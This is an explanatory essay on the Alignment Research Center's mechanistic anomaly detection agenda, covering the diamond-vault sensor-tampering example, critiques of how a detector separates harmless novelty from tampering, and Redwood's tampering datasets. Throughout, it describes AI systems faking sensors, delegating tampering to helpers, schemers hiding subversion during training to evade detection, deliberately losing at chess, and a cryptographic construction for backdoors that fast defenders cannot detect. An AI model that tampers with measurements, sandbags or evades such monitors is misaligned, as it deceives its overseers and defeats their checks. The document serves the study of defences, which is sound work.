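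The Alignment Research Center was less worried about delegation in its earlier post on distinguishing mechanisms. A helper still has to carry out the tampering, so a method that works on an AI acting alone might well work on its helpers too. The Center therefore advises against dropping a method only because it fails on delegated tampering, and suggests watching closely for signs that an AI is handing over the job. That seems a reasonable order for the research, but it doesn't give the owners a test for the crew, because the steps they would need to delete are in the crew's plan, which the owners don't have.

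In a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, ARC agrees with part of the objection. If an AI builds another AI, both the first AI and its owners will be unsure whether the new one is aligned. ARC offers no guarantee that an aligned AI will solve this problem. The reply covers an honest AI that might build a bad successor by mistake, not an AI that sets up a helper to fool the cameras.

### Leaving out gravity

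Leaving a step out of a plan means the AI doesn't take that step, but it is less clear what it means to leave a fact out of an explanation. Matolcsi gives the example of an honest defence that works partly because gravity is constant. He has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the predicted picture contradictory.

Deleting a fact that has nothing to do with tampering could easily make the predicted sensor readings contradict each other. If the predictor took the deletion to mean that things no longer have weight, the diamond might still appear on camera while the pressure plate beneath it registered nothing. The test would then reject an honest plan.

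The two-sensor rule avoids this because it may leave out only what the trusted cases don't need, and they need gravity. The new test could use the same restriction, but the owners would again need a trusted set and an explanation of it. Matolcsi says there may be a version based on deleting parts of explanations that he failed to understand. In most of the discussions he remembers, people had something like deleting actions in mind. He saw no concrete plan for connecting the idea to the rest of ARC's research, and it seemed to him that it was added after the original method had trouble with unfamiliar situations.

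### When the robber goes for the cameras

So far, only the AI has been a threat to the cameras. Now suppose the robber fakes every camera he can reach, whether or not he gets the diamond. The AI responds with an honest three-step plan: lock the vault, guard camera 1 and guard camera 2.

| Steps the AI carries out | Diamond | Camera 1 | Camera 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | safe | diamond | diamond |
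| Lock vault, guard camera 1 | safe | diamond | diamond (fake) |
| Lock vault, guard camera 2 | safe | diamond (fake) | diamond |
| Lock vault | safe | diamond (fake) | diamond (fake) |
| Guard both cameras | stolen | empty | empty |
| Guard camera 1 | stolen | empty | diamond (fake) |
| Guard camera 2 | stolen | diamond (fake) | empty |
| None | stolen | diamond (fake) | diamond (fake) |

The full plan keeps the diamond safe and both cameras accurate. But if the AI guards only one camera and leaves the vault unlocked, the cameras' pictures contradict each other. This happens in two of the eight combinations of steps, so the owners reject the plan.

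The owners would accept an AI that did nothing. Its plan has no steps to leave out, the robber's two fakes agree, and the predicted footage shows a diamond. The test looks for tampering by the AI, so it doesn't protect the owners when someone else tampers. Using it in training would also teach the AI to leave the cameras unguarded, since the test rejects plans that guard them.

According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. Roger and colleagues also acknowledge it, writing that their approach can't distinguish successful tampering from cases where an AI protects the measurements from other people's tampering. Somebody attempted to tamper in both cases, so people would plausibly see evidence of it. Roger and colleagues add that if the two could be distinguished, it might be possible to train an AI to protect the measurements.

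A cleverer way of reading the results wouldn't be enough. Suppose the robber can reach only camera 1 and always fakes it. An honest AI locks the vault, while a dishonest one leaves it open and fakes camera 2. If either AI skips its one step, camera 1 shows a fake diamond and camera 2 shows an empty vault. If it takes the step, both cameras show a diamond. The readings are the same for both plans, so no rule that uses only those readings can accept the lock and reject the fake.

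The owners could tell these two plans apart if they could also remove the robber's tampering. They would need the predictor to work out what would happen if the robber still tried to steal the diamond but left camera 1 alone. Only the dishonest plan would then produce contradictions, because camera 1 would show an empty vault and camera 2 a diamond. But to get that prediction, the owners would have to find the robber's tampering in the predictor's model of events and remove it without removing the theft. If they could find tampering there, they could probably look for the AI's tampering in the same way and would have little need for partial plans.

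How much this matters depends on the job. Roger and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that tampering by others is "not relevant in most scenarios", and Matolcsi considers it somewhat serious but less worrying than the other problems. An AI that writes software for a company may never meet anyone who wants to falsify its test results. There, the false alarms would be much rarer than under a rule that flags every new mechanism. An AI that guards something valuable is more likely to encounter tampering by others, because a thief has an obvious reason to hide a theft.

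Other people may also want to make an honest AI look bad. In the stories that make up one of Redwood's test sets, an AI has to reach a profit target, and an auditor checks the result by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing transactions. In some stories, somebody else tampers with these checks so that the AI seems to have missed its target. Suppose a rival forges a website that shows too little money. An honest AI would earn the profit and get the forgery taken down. If it earned the profit but left the forgery up, the bank would confirm the money by phone while the website showed too little, and the test would count that contradiction against the AI.

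Even an accident can make the cameras contradict each other. If a storm freezes camera 1 on an old picture of the diamond, an honest plan might be to restart the camera and lock the vault. If neither step is taken, the robber takes the diamond, and camera 1 still shows it while camera 2 shows an empty vault.

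## The case that no usable line exists

David Matolcsi left ARC because he no longer believed its plan could work, but ARC features his criticisms on its website as a study of obstacles it faces. Among other criticisms, he finds it hard to believe that anyone can draw the line between tampering and harmless novelty in the right place.

In his main example, none of the trusted cases involve nanobots. A robber then builds a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the nanobots carrying the diamond, which falls back into place without leaving the vault. The cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there, but it is unclear whether it stayed in the vault "for the usual reason".

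A detector that accepts this defence must still reject a swarm of nanobots that takes the diamond and leaves some nanobots behind, arranged in the same shape. Both involve nanobots and physics absent from the trusted cases, and both end with something diamond-shaped in front of the cameras.

The nanobot case is harder than Filan's example of a devil who plays chess for the diamond. The chess game takes place away from the diamond, so a detector could ignore it by examining only the step from the diamond to the cameras. The nanobots fight inside the vault, where they touch the diamond and may block the light. A predictor that usually treats the diamond as one solid object might have to track particles to follow the fight. The step from the diamond to the cameras could then also be new, and even the two-sensor rule might flag the honest defence.

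### Would a different drill be enough?

Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that a detector based only on trusted examples would probably flag the nanobot defence, but they disagreed with him about how often such false alarms would happen. He expects them constantly, whenever the robber brings a somewhat different drilling machine. The others expected only more outlandish events to set off the alarm if the AI was honest.

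Whether a detector flags a harmless novelty can depend on how the predictor works. Suppose a steel door stops every drill, and two predictors forecast the same footage. One calculates the damage to the door from the drill's hardness, speed and force. A new drill changes the numbers, but the mechanism stays the same. The other has learned a separate rule for each drill in its training data, plus a fallback for unfamiliar machines that the trusted cases never needed. A new drill would trigger the fallback, and the detector would flag the case.

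Matolcsi isn't sure that he and his colleagues really disagree, since ARC has no algorithm for this task or even an idea of what one could look like. Until it has one, the claim that a new drill will set off the alarm isn't a definite prediction, and his pessimism about drills is as hard to test as his colleagues' optimism. If an algorithm existed, researchers could run it on a hundred kinds of drill and count the alarms.

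### Too narrow or too broad

The same difficulty arises when the detector has to catch a schemer, an AI that behaves well only until it can gain power by doing otherwise. Matolcsi expects many false alarms in new situations if the owners define the AI's usual reasons narrowly. If they define them broadly, a betrayal may count as normal, because the schemer has always done whatever was most useful at the time for gaining power in the long term, whether that was behaving well in training or attacking now.

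Filan raised this objection with Xu in 2023, saying he wasn't sure what notion of a reasoning mechanism would separate a creative response to a crisis from a takeover that uses the crisis as cover. The table shows the effect each of three possible definitions would have.

| Why the AI's actions looked good in training | New drill | Nanobot defence | Schemer's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| It locked the door against a familiar drill | flag | flag | flag |
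| It did what would keep the diamond safe | pass | pass | flag |
| It did what served its long-term goal | pass | pass | pass |

The owners would like to use the middle definition, but they don't know whether their AI is a schemer. A schemer would have protected the diamond only as a means to its long-term goal, so that goal would be the explanation that covers all of its behaviour.

Christiano's rule flags a new case if even one sub-explanation fails on it, so a narrow explanation can trigger the alarm even if a broad one is also true. As with the AI that waits for day 50, a sub-explanation can assume that the schemer's check always returns the answer it gave in training. The rule also produces more false alarms, because "are there nanobots in the vault?" had the same answer in every trusted case too.

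In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post about mechanistic anomaly detection, Vikrant Varma suggested how a scheming model could escape detection. Deceptive reasoning might help produce the model's outputs throughout training, perhaps because the model had read the post, and that reasoning would then be part of the normal explanation for those outputs. Christiano again proposed holding fixed the conclusion that this reasoning always reached in training.

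That answer works only if the model reached the same conclusion in every trusted case, or nearly every one. Matolcsi points out that a schemer may already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion during training, so its later attack wouldn't be entirely new. He thinks it is probably impossible to build a training set that is diverse enough to be useful but contains no such misbehaviour.

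Suppose each good-looking result has a single reason, and hidden subversion is the reason for 0.5% of them. If the owners set ε at 0.1%, no plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out the subversion, so an attack that works through the same mechanism will pass. Setting ε at 1% would catch the attack, but it would also flag every honest mechanism that accounts for 1% or less of the good-looking results.

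*MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes from outside ARC, considers penalising complicated explanations as a way to decide how broadly to define normal behaviour. If a model is planning something evil, an explanation that covers only its usual good behaviour is simpler than one that also covers the rare exceptions. The simpler explanation is also worse, and the notes leave open how to weigh simplicity against quality. They reject the option of just choosing the narrow definition, because many inputs in deployment will differ somewhat from the training data, and a method that flags a large amount of behaviour is unacceptable.

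### Facts that need no explanation

Matolcsi sees another line-drawing problem before the detector receives any new case, when ARC tries to explain the model's ordinary behaviour. A language model that reads "Barack" will often continue with "Obama". The full reason lies in American political history, which no study of the model's weights will recover, so the explanation has to accept some facts as given by the training data.

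But if the explanation can include facts without explaining them, it could also include "the model behaves nicely when a prompt asks it to". That would fit the trusted cases perfectly, but we would learn nothing about a schemer from it. Matolcsi didn't see how ARC could separate harmless unexplained facts from those that might hide deception.

Christiano answered him in 2026. ARC had once considered leaving some facts about computation unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns, and Christiano agreed that this was worrying. ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from the computation itself. It will accept without explanation only facts about data from outside the computation, and will prefer simple ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the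 model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

This is a good answer in principle, since it replaces a sharp line with a preference for simplicity. ARC hasn't tested it, but Christiano thinks a test could follow quickly once ARC can explain neural networks in purely computational settings, where there are no outside data. Even if the approach works and the predictor models the fight perfectly, the owners would still have to decide whether the nanobot defence was normal.

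### Comparing the AI with a slow model that people trust

ARC often avoided the question of what counts as normal by studying an easier problem called safe distillation. Suppose people have a trusted model, *T*, that solves its tasks by thinking for a very long time, and they train a faster model, *U*, to give the same answers. *U* may be a schemer that gives good answers only during training. The goal is to build a detector that takes no longer to run than *U* and flags when *U* does something *T* would not have.

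The exact definition of an anomaly is now a disagreement with *T*. If *T* would also have sent out the nanobots, sending them out is not an anomaly, however new it is.

This works best when there is only one right answer. There are usually many safe ways to protect a vault, so *U* might lock the door where *T* would have guarded the window. The owners could instead have *T* judge whether *U*'s plan would lead to a catastrophe. But *T* would then have to understand the nanobots well enough to judge the plan, and remain trustworthy after thinking for so long. Matolcsi calls that trustworthiness a hidden assumption, and remembers only a vague proposal for checking it.

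*T* is too slow to run on every action, so the detector has to work out *T*'s answer from what happens inside *U*. This might be possible in theory, because *U* learned to solve the same problems and may contain the information needed to predict *T*'s answer. Matolcsi had the impression that ARC hoped to match parts of *U*'s computation with parts of *T*'s that played the same role.

Matolcsi objects with an example from chess. Let *U* be a strong neural network and *T* the minimax algorithm, which chooses a move by working through every possible continuation. With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking ahead ten moves by each player means examining around 35²⁰, or 8 × 10³⁰, sequences. The network doesn't run this search, yet the two often choose the same move. Matolcsi can't imagine which of the network's activations would correspond to which parts of the search. Without such a match,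 he doesn't see how to explain why the two usually agree, or how to detect when the network is losing on purpose.

Matolcsi thinks more realistic cases are about as hopeless. *U* might answer in a single pass through its network, while *T* writes out long chains of reasoning, searches the web and consults people. An explanation of why they agree would then have to include facts about what is on the web. He concludes that having *T* doesn't help much, and that researchers would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples. This is a serious objection because, as he understood it, ARC expected that solving the general problem would require solving safe distillation.

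In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano has since described a different way to handle chess. He says that a good explanation of a chess AI should let people estimate its chance of winning from a given position with less computation than playing out many games. If the AI decided to lose, the estimate would fall even without an explicit statement in the explanation that the AI isn't trying, because whatever makes the AI try also makes it more likely to win. This requires the rules of chess and an analysis of both players, but no match with minimax.

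If ARC can produce such estimates, they answer much of Matolcsi's chess objection. The vault is different, because the rules of chess define a win and nothing comparable defines a safe diamond. If the owners ask how likely the cameras are to show a diamond, an AI that puts a good photograph in front of them will get a high estimate. Christiano accepts that questions about observations will eventually fall short, and that ARC will have to do the philosophical work of referring to what causes those observations.

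### What ARC's researchers say in reply

Christiano identifies the main philosophical assumption behind mechanistic anomaly detection, which he calls fuzzy. It is that if every small explanation of the model's behaviour on the training set also applies to a new input, then the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. If the assumption is true, the owners can infer from the absence of an alarm that the AI doesn't know of anything strange. It doesn't imply that an alarm means danger, so it could hold even if the nanobots set off the alarm every time.

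Christiano has mostly responded to false alarms by proposing to start with easier cases. In the comments on the 2022 Alignment Research Center post, he argued that ELK and deceptive alignment are hard and worth solving even if new situations resemble the old ones, and that people are unlikely to learn much about changed situations before solving this simpler problem.

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, lists false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection among the objections that worry him most. He responds that the research doesn't depend on this use. He wants a formal theory of explanations that people can convincingly apply to neural networks, and he thinks it would very likely be useful for something. He sees detecting anomalies as a way to test the theory and refine the plan, and he is willing to revise it. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives the vault's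 owners no reason to expect a usable line between harmless novelty and tampering.

Xu expected that a method which worked in familiar situations would also work in new ones. He told Filan that there seemed to be many approaches to try, which was a guess about future research. The two main approaches so far, the two-sensor rule and the search for contradictions, have not produced a working algorithm.

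Matolcsi reports that his colleagues usually gave ARC's ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero. In 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He still thinks the work is worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

### ARC's position in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now gives mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority than it once did. An earlier overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, described it as the approach to telling mechanisms apart that ARC then found most promising. In his 2026 overview for ARC, Michael Winer, speaking for himself, lists five ingredients of its plan for aligning a powerful AI and marks only this one as optional. The method has mostly been set aside for now and still lacks a well-defined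 conjecture. Winer also writes that, if it worked, it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano set out the newer plan, in which ARC will look for explanations of how a neural network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train it against those predictions. The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

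Christiano's 10% estimate covers three goals: finding explanations automatically and efficiently, extending the methods to models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to estimate behaviour accurately. None of these requires defining the normal reason, so ARC could achieve all three and still have no way to tell the nanobot defence from a fake. He has postponed the question of how to refer to a diamond as the hidden cause of what the cameras show, and calls his ideas about it "far from a complete story".

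The vault's problem remains even without mechanistic anomaly detection. Another of Winer's ingredients is a mathematical function that scores an AI's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. He writes that it is a real technical problem to distinguish an AI that makes the world good from one that makes the user think the world is good, and he considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. If the function scores only camera footage, even a perfect estimator would correctly predict a high score for the photograph in front of the lens.

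## Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

The dispute over nanobots is about which mechanisms a detector should flag, which presupposes that it can tell them apart. In 2022 Christiano was unsure of this. In the Alignment Research Center post on distinguishing mechanisms, he asked whether a model could reach the same output in two clearly different ways while no feasible computation could work out which of them had produced it. A computation is feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If a real diamond and a photograph were such a pair, a rule that compares mechanisms could not separate them.

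### A composite number that passes for a prime

Christiano's best example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, pick a random smaller number *a*, called the base, and divide *a*ⁿ by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes with every base. Most composite numbers fail after a base or two, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, also pass with every base. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

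It passes because of a coincidence in its factors. If a prime *p* doesn't divide *a*, then *a*^(*p*−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. For 3, 11 and 17, the values of *p* − 1 are 2, 10 and 16, and all of them divide 560:

560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35

So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of the three primes that doesn't divide *a*, which means *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If one of the primes does divide *a*, then *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* both leave remainder 0. Two numbers that leave the same remainders when divided by 3, 11 and 17 also leave the same remainder when divided by 561, so 561 passes for every base.

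Christiano uses one condition to cover both primes and Carmichael numbers passing the test: *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for every prime *p* that divides *n*. (Strictly, *n* must also have no repeated prime factor. The number 9 meets his condition but fails the test with base 3.) A prime meets the condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number meets it because several unrelated divisions happen to leave no remainder.

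The Miller–Rabin test uses nearly the same arithmetic but also checks the results along the way. If *n* is an odd prime, the only remainders whose square leaves 1 are 1 and *n* − 1. The test therefore starts from *a*^(*n*−1) and keeps halving the exponent. With base 2, it exposes 561 in two steps:

| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only such roots would be 1 and −1. The root 67 also yields the factorization 561 = 33 × 17, because 67² − 1 = 66 × 68, and 561 shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68.

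### Tampering as a Carmichael number

Suppose people had only the Fermat test, and had invented the concept of a prime to explain why some numbers pass. Below one million, 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers pass with every base, so a random number that passes is almost certainly prime. Suppose they then ask an AI for a multiple of 17, larger than 17 itself, that passes. No prime qualifies, so an AI that tries the multiples in order, with enough bases, will return 561, which is a Carmichael number.

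In the vault example, a safe diamond corresponds to a prime, a diamond on camera to passing the Fermat test, and tampering to a Carmichael number. The Fermat test applies the same repeated multiplication to the Carmichael number 561 as to the prime 563, and no step represents "prime" or "composite". A predictor might forecast footage in the same way, without working out whether the diamond is there. This would cause little trouble with ordinary plans, but if the owners ask for something that honest plans rarely achieve and tampering often does, the search will find the tampering.

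Christiano finds this situation extremely weird, because in some sense the predictor doesn't know about the theft and so couldn't report it honestly. He is reluctant to dismiss this as a lack of ability unrelated to alignment, since the AI would still be picking competent, creative actions that disempower people. The predictor only has to forecast correctly that a trick will look good for the search to select it.

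### A better test exists, but who finds it?

Miller–Rabin can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, so they aren't a counterexample to the hope that mechanisms can be told apart. The difficulty is finding such a test automatically. If training had produced the Fermat test inside a model, and its owners had to find a stronger test without knowing any number theory, nothing in the Fermat test would point them to the fact about square roots that Miller–Rabin uses.

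Another strong test, a randomised version of the AKS test, replaces the base *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is an algebraic symbol, and checks whether (*a* + *X*)ⁿ equals *a* + *X*ⁿ once each coefficient is replaced by its remainder on division by *n*. Treating a small power of *X* as 1 keeps the calculation short. All the middle terms vanish when *n* is prime, but some remain when *n* is 561 and *a* is 1, including the *X*³ term. Both strong tests are somewhat more complicated than Fermat's, so learning one from scratch might take far more training.

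Christiano hoped to specify a stronger test by pointing at parts of the Fermat test and adding an instruction such as "randomise these". If this description needed fewer parameters than the Fermat test, searching for the stronger test should be no harder than searching for the Fermat test. He thought this plausible, particularly for AKS. But the method would have to reveal something fundamental about primes that nobody knew until the 1970s, without using any facts about numbers. He chose primes because they looked like the most hopeless case, and said that success there would make him meaningfully more optimistic about other cases.

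Joe Benton pointed out in a reply that the post conflated two claims. The first is that a fast detector exists, meaning that for a given model, some program takes an input and reports which mechanism the model used. The second is that people can find the detector, meaning that some fast procedure takes the model and produces that program. For primes the detector exists, but nobody has a general procedure that would have produced it, and the vault's owners need such a procedure.

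Christiano didn't think such a procedure could work on every model, because somebody could deliberately scramble a model's code. He wanted a weaker version, in which the procedure also receives a hint that is no harder to learn than the model. He reasoned that if training can find a scrambled model, it can also find the unscrambled one. He still gave priority to the question of whether detectors exist, because it is easier and because a case with no detector would be the main reason to expect the hints to fail.

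Benton suspected that fast detectors exist for tampering, though not for every pair of mechanisms, partly because aligning an AI capable of tampering would otherwise be hopeless. That is a good reason to work on the assumption that such detectors exist, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### One chance in five

In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He thought it would be odd for hidden structure to change what a circuit does without leaving a detectable trace. He also knew of no function that has two clearly different mechanisms but no known fast way to tell them apart.

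He had more reasons for doubt. A claim about every circuit is also a claim about number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and few claims that sweeping turn out to be true. Some known calculations show that a structure exists without finding it. A number that fails the Fermat test must be composite, but the test doesn't find its factors. The determinant of a suitable grid of numbers can show that every worker in an office can get a job they are qualified for, without showing who gets which job. The lack of a counterexample is also weak evidence while "distinct mechanisms" has no definition, because few mathematicians can search for counterexamples without one. Those who do may be tempted to change which mechanisms count as distinct whenever they meet an awkward case.

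The other 80% includes cases where two obscure arithmetical mechanisms are impossible to separate but diamonds and photographs are still easy to tell apart, so it is not the probability that tampering is undetectable. But if the diamond and the photograph were such a pair, the owners would face what the earlier Alignment Research Center post on explaining model behaviour calls a deeper problem than ELK. Even with perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated cases, they could not train a reporter to say whether the diamond was there, because no feasible reporter could compute the answer. Understanding the predictor's internals wouldn't help either if what they understood was something like the Fermat test.

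### Making the sensors harder to fool

If the general claim fails, the owners have to rely on some feature of tampering other than its unusual mechanism. The Alignment Research Center post suggests using many redundant sensors, and teams who try to defeat them, to make tampering harder than the job itself. One reader proposed a security tag inside the diamond, powered by light, that constantly proves its identity to a laser. A thief would have to copy the tag's secret between two frames of a high-speed camera.

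Hardened sensors have an advantage that Christiano doesn't discuss. They work without comparing a plan to earlier plans, so a defence can't set off an alarm just by being new. If faking every reading is harder than stopping the robber, a search for the easiest plan that produces good readings will find one that actually stops the robber.

Christiano thinks the sensors only need to provide enough evidence to settle a debate about whether a set of recordings might result from tampering, and that the judges could apply a very conservative standard. That standard would bring back some of the false alarms, because judges who look for anything avoidably odd will certainly find it in footage of two nanobot swarms fighting.

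He has two larger worries. The first is that a "sensor reading" might just mean whatever ends up in a file in some data centre, in which case an AI that seized the data centre would control every sensor at once. The second, which he also raised in 2021, is that the situation would be unstable, because only the balance of physical power would stop the most capable AIs from tampering.

A less demanding goal is to make the sensors good enough that nobody fools them by accident. Tampering would then require a planner that aims at it, and the planner might contain evidence of that aim even if the predictor doesn't. An example from prime numbers gives this idea a little support. If 6*k* + 1, 12*k* + 1 and 18*k* + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number, and *k* = 1 gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. Anyone who makes Carmichael numbers this way knows their factors, and so knows they are composite.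 But Christiano says the prime example is hard to adapt to planners, and he suspects that a planner could propose successful plans without separating the mechanisms.

His vaguest fallback is to define what it means for an AI to know that it is tampering, and then check that the AI would always know. The property of being prime is close to a bare fact, with little internal structure. But a predictor that models the robber, the diamond and the light in mechanical detail may be unable to forecast the fake picture without representing the theft.

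### What the backdoor theorems prove

The closest thing to a theorem on this question concerns backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently on a trigger input. Christiano and colleagues defined a game in which an attacker can change at most a fraction ε of a function's outputs. The trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has chosen the original function. Otherwise, the attacker could take any two functions that almost agree, choose an input on which they differ as the trigger, and call either function the original.

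A defender with unlimited computing time can use the function's answers on a small random sample to predict its answer on the suspicious input. A small sample will probably miss the few altered inputs, so the prediction usually matches the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual answer. The best success rate a defender can guarantee provably lies between 1 − 15*d*ε and 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2, as long as these are above one half, where *d* is the VC dimension (a measure of how rich the class of functions is). For *d* = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, the range is 98.5% to 99.95%.

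ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies this to an AI that behaves well only in training. The VC dimension of a neural network is roughly its number of parameters. If the AI misbehaved often enough to put ε above the defender's limit, ordinary training would probably have removed the behaviour. So ε is probably below the limit, and defence ought to be possible. But ARC doubts that the voting method would transfer, because it relies on avoiding a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive AI decides when to misbehave by careful reasoning. A new model trained on the AI's answers could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the original.

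Things look worse for a defender who has to work in feasible time. Christiano and colleagues proved that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples, and for some other classes too. It doesn't exist for circuits of polynomial size (networks of logic gates whose number grows as a fixed power of the number of inputs), given two cryptographic assumptions:

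- One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.
- Indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a fast way of scrambling circuits, after which nobody can feasibly tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour was the source.

The attacker begins with a function whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key, and scrambles the circuit that computes it. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they "puncture" the key, so that it works everywhere else but gives no usable information about the answer at the trigger. They then write the wrong answer for the trigger directly into the circuit and scramble the result. If they had written in the right answer, the circuit would behave exactly like the original, and the scrambling would hide the change. To tell the wrong answer from the right one, the defender would need the information that the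 puncturing removed. A fast defender can therefore do barely better than guessing, although one with unlimited time would almost always succeed.

Benton's distinction limits this result, because a perfect, fast detector for the backdoored circuit does exist. It only has to compare the input with the trigger, but nobody can find it by studying the circuit. Under the two assumptions, the theorem therefore rules out a general procedure for extracting detectors from finished models, but it gives no example of two mechanisms that no fast detector can separate. The result also depends on an attacker skilled in cryptography. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise, but considers it much more plausible that a network could become obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already find most trained networks hard to understand.

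### A defence that flags long branches

One result in the same paper comes close to anomaly detection by mechanism. A decision tree routes an input through yes-or-no questions to the end of a branch, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a branch with *k* different questions receives one input in 2ᵏ. A backdoor that changes very few answers will nearly always put the trigger at the end of a long branch, so the defender flags every input that ends up there.

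For a tree with 1,000 branches and a target of 99%, the defender flags branches that receive at most one input in 100,000, which are those with 17 or more questions. Together, these branches receive at most 1% of random inputs, so the false alarm rate is at most 1%. The guarantee requires the backdoor to change fewer than one answer in ten billion.

The cap holds only while inputs stay uniformly random. If honest inputs start reaching a long branch, every one of them sets off the alarm. The defender knows which branch each input took, but this doesn't help, because a branch's length is unrelated to whether its answer is honest.

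In other computations even the rarity can be hard to spot. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula that differs from the original on a single input. Each of its gates receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so a defender who checked the gates individually would find nothing unusual. An equivalent formula contains a part that almost never switches on, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula before checking it.

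### Watching the model learn

In the circuit construction, a defender who had the original key could recompute the right answer and catch the trigger immediately. The key existed while the attacker was building the circuit, which suggested to ARC that a record of how a model was made could make detection feasible even if the finished model is too obfuscated to analyze.

In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which would make analysing finished weights hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record each new structure as training adds it and pass it to the tool that estimates the model's behaviour. If the model learns that a certain chemical improves refrigerators and destroys the ozone layer, the tool should receive that information at the same time. ARC has not yet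 fully understood any non-trivial example of how to use such structure, and Winer says continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives some support to the idea that backdoors are harder to hide when they are installed through training. Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model the condition that triggers the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover the condition by running the same training procedure. In experiments on four language models, a condition with a simple secret key became easier to recover as the attack became more effective. When the key made the condition a hard cryptographic problem, both the attack and the recovery stayed at chance.

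The vault's owners couldn't run this defence because they have no labelled examples of tampering. It also wouldn't help with Carmichael numbers, because a model that learned the Fermat test learned it from examples labelled "passes" or "fails", and training on them again would produce the same test. A full record of the training would include the attacker's key, but it wouldn't include a way to separate primes from Carmichael numbers if training never required one.

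### The question since 2022

By 2026, nobody had settled Christiano's question or even stated it precisely, but ARC has stated a related claim precisely. It concerns reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output, with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. By chance, about one in 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in *n* zeros should give an output that also ends in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, that is about a thousand cases among a million inputs. If a circuit has no such cases, something in its structure presumably prevents them.

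ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* conjectures that a short hint is always enough to point out this structure. Specifically, it conjectures that some fast checking program accepts every such circuit when given a suitable short hint, but that for 99% of random circuits, no hint makes the program accept. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks without claiming that it is true or false.

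Proving either conjecture would show that short hints exist, but the owners would still have to find them and use them to tell two mechanisms apart on a particular input. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives less than even odds that explanations can be found efficiently enough.

### A detector that separates everything

Even if somebody proved the strongest version of Christiano's claim, and the owners built a fast detector that could distinguish any two mechanisms, they still couldn't use it to tell whether a difference was harmless or due to tampering. As in Christiano's three-path graph, the detector would distinguish a new defence from a quiet night just as reliably as it distinguished the photograph from the diamond.

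Christiano planned to look for special features of tampering only if the general claim turned out to be false. These features could also provide new defences, so they are worth looking for even if the claim is true. For example, half-finished tampering leaves contradictions behind, and checking for them requires only the predicted footage. This check could therefore expose a plan with two separate photographs even if nothing inside the predictor distinguished a photograph from a diamond.

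## Experiments with tampered measurements

Researchers could also train a detector on contradictory measurements. In 2023 Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research released four datasets of honest and faked measurements, which they used in the first experiments to test the structure that Christiano's theory describes. The language models they used are now very old, so the exact scores are mostly of historical interest. The design is still useful because every detector has to handle benign novelty.

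In each dataset, the untrusted part covers a wider and harder range of situations than the trusted part. Its real positives are therefore genuine successes that look different from the trusted ones, and a good detector has to pass them and still catch the fake positives. The main metric is an AUROC computed only on real and fake positives, which is the chance that the detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. A detector that only recognises unfamiliar cases will score about 0.5 if real and fake positives are equally unfamiliar.

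### Four datasets

| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Real positives | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault code | 25,000 | 20% | 32% | 8% |
| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 16% | 13% |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 36% | 4.5% |

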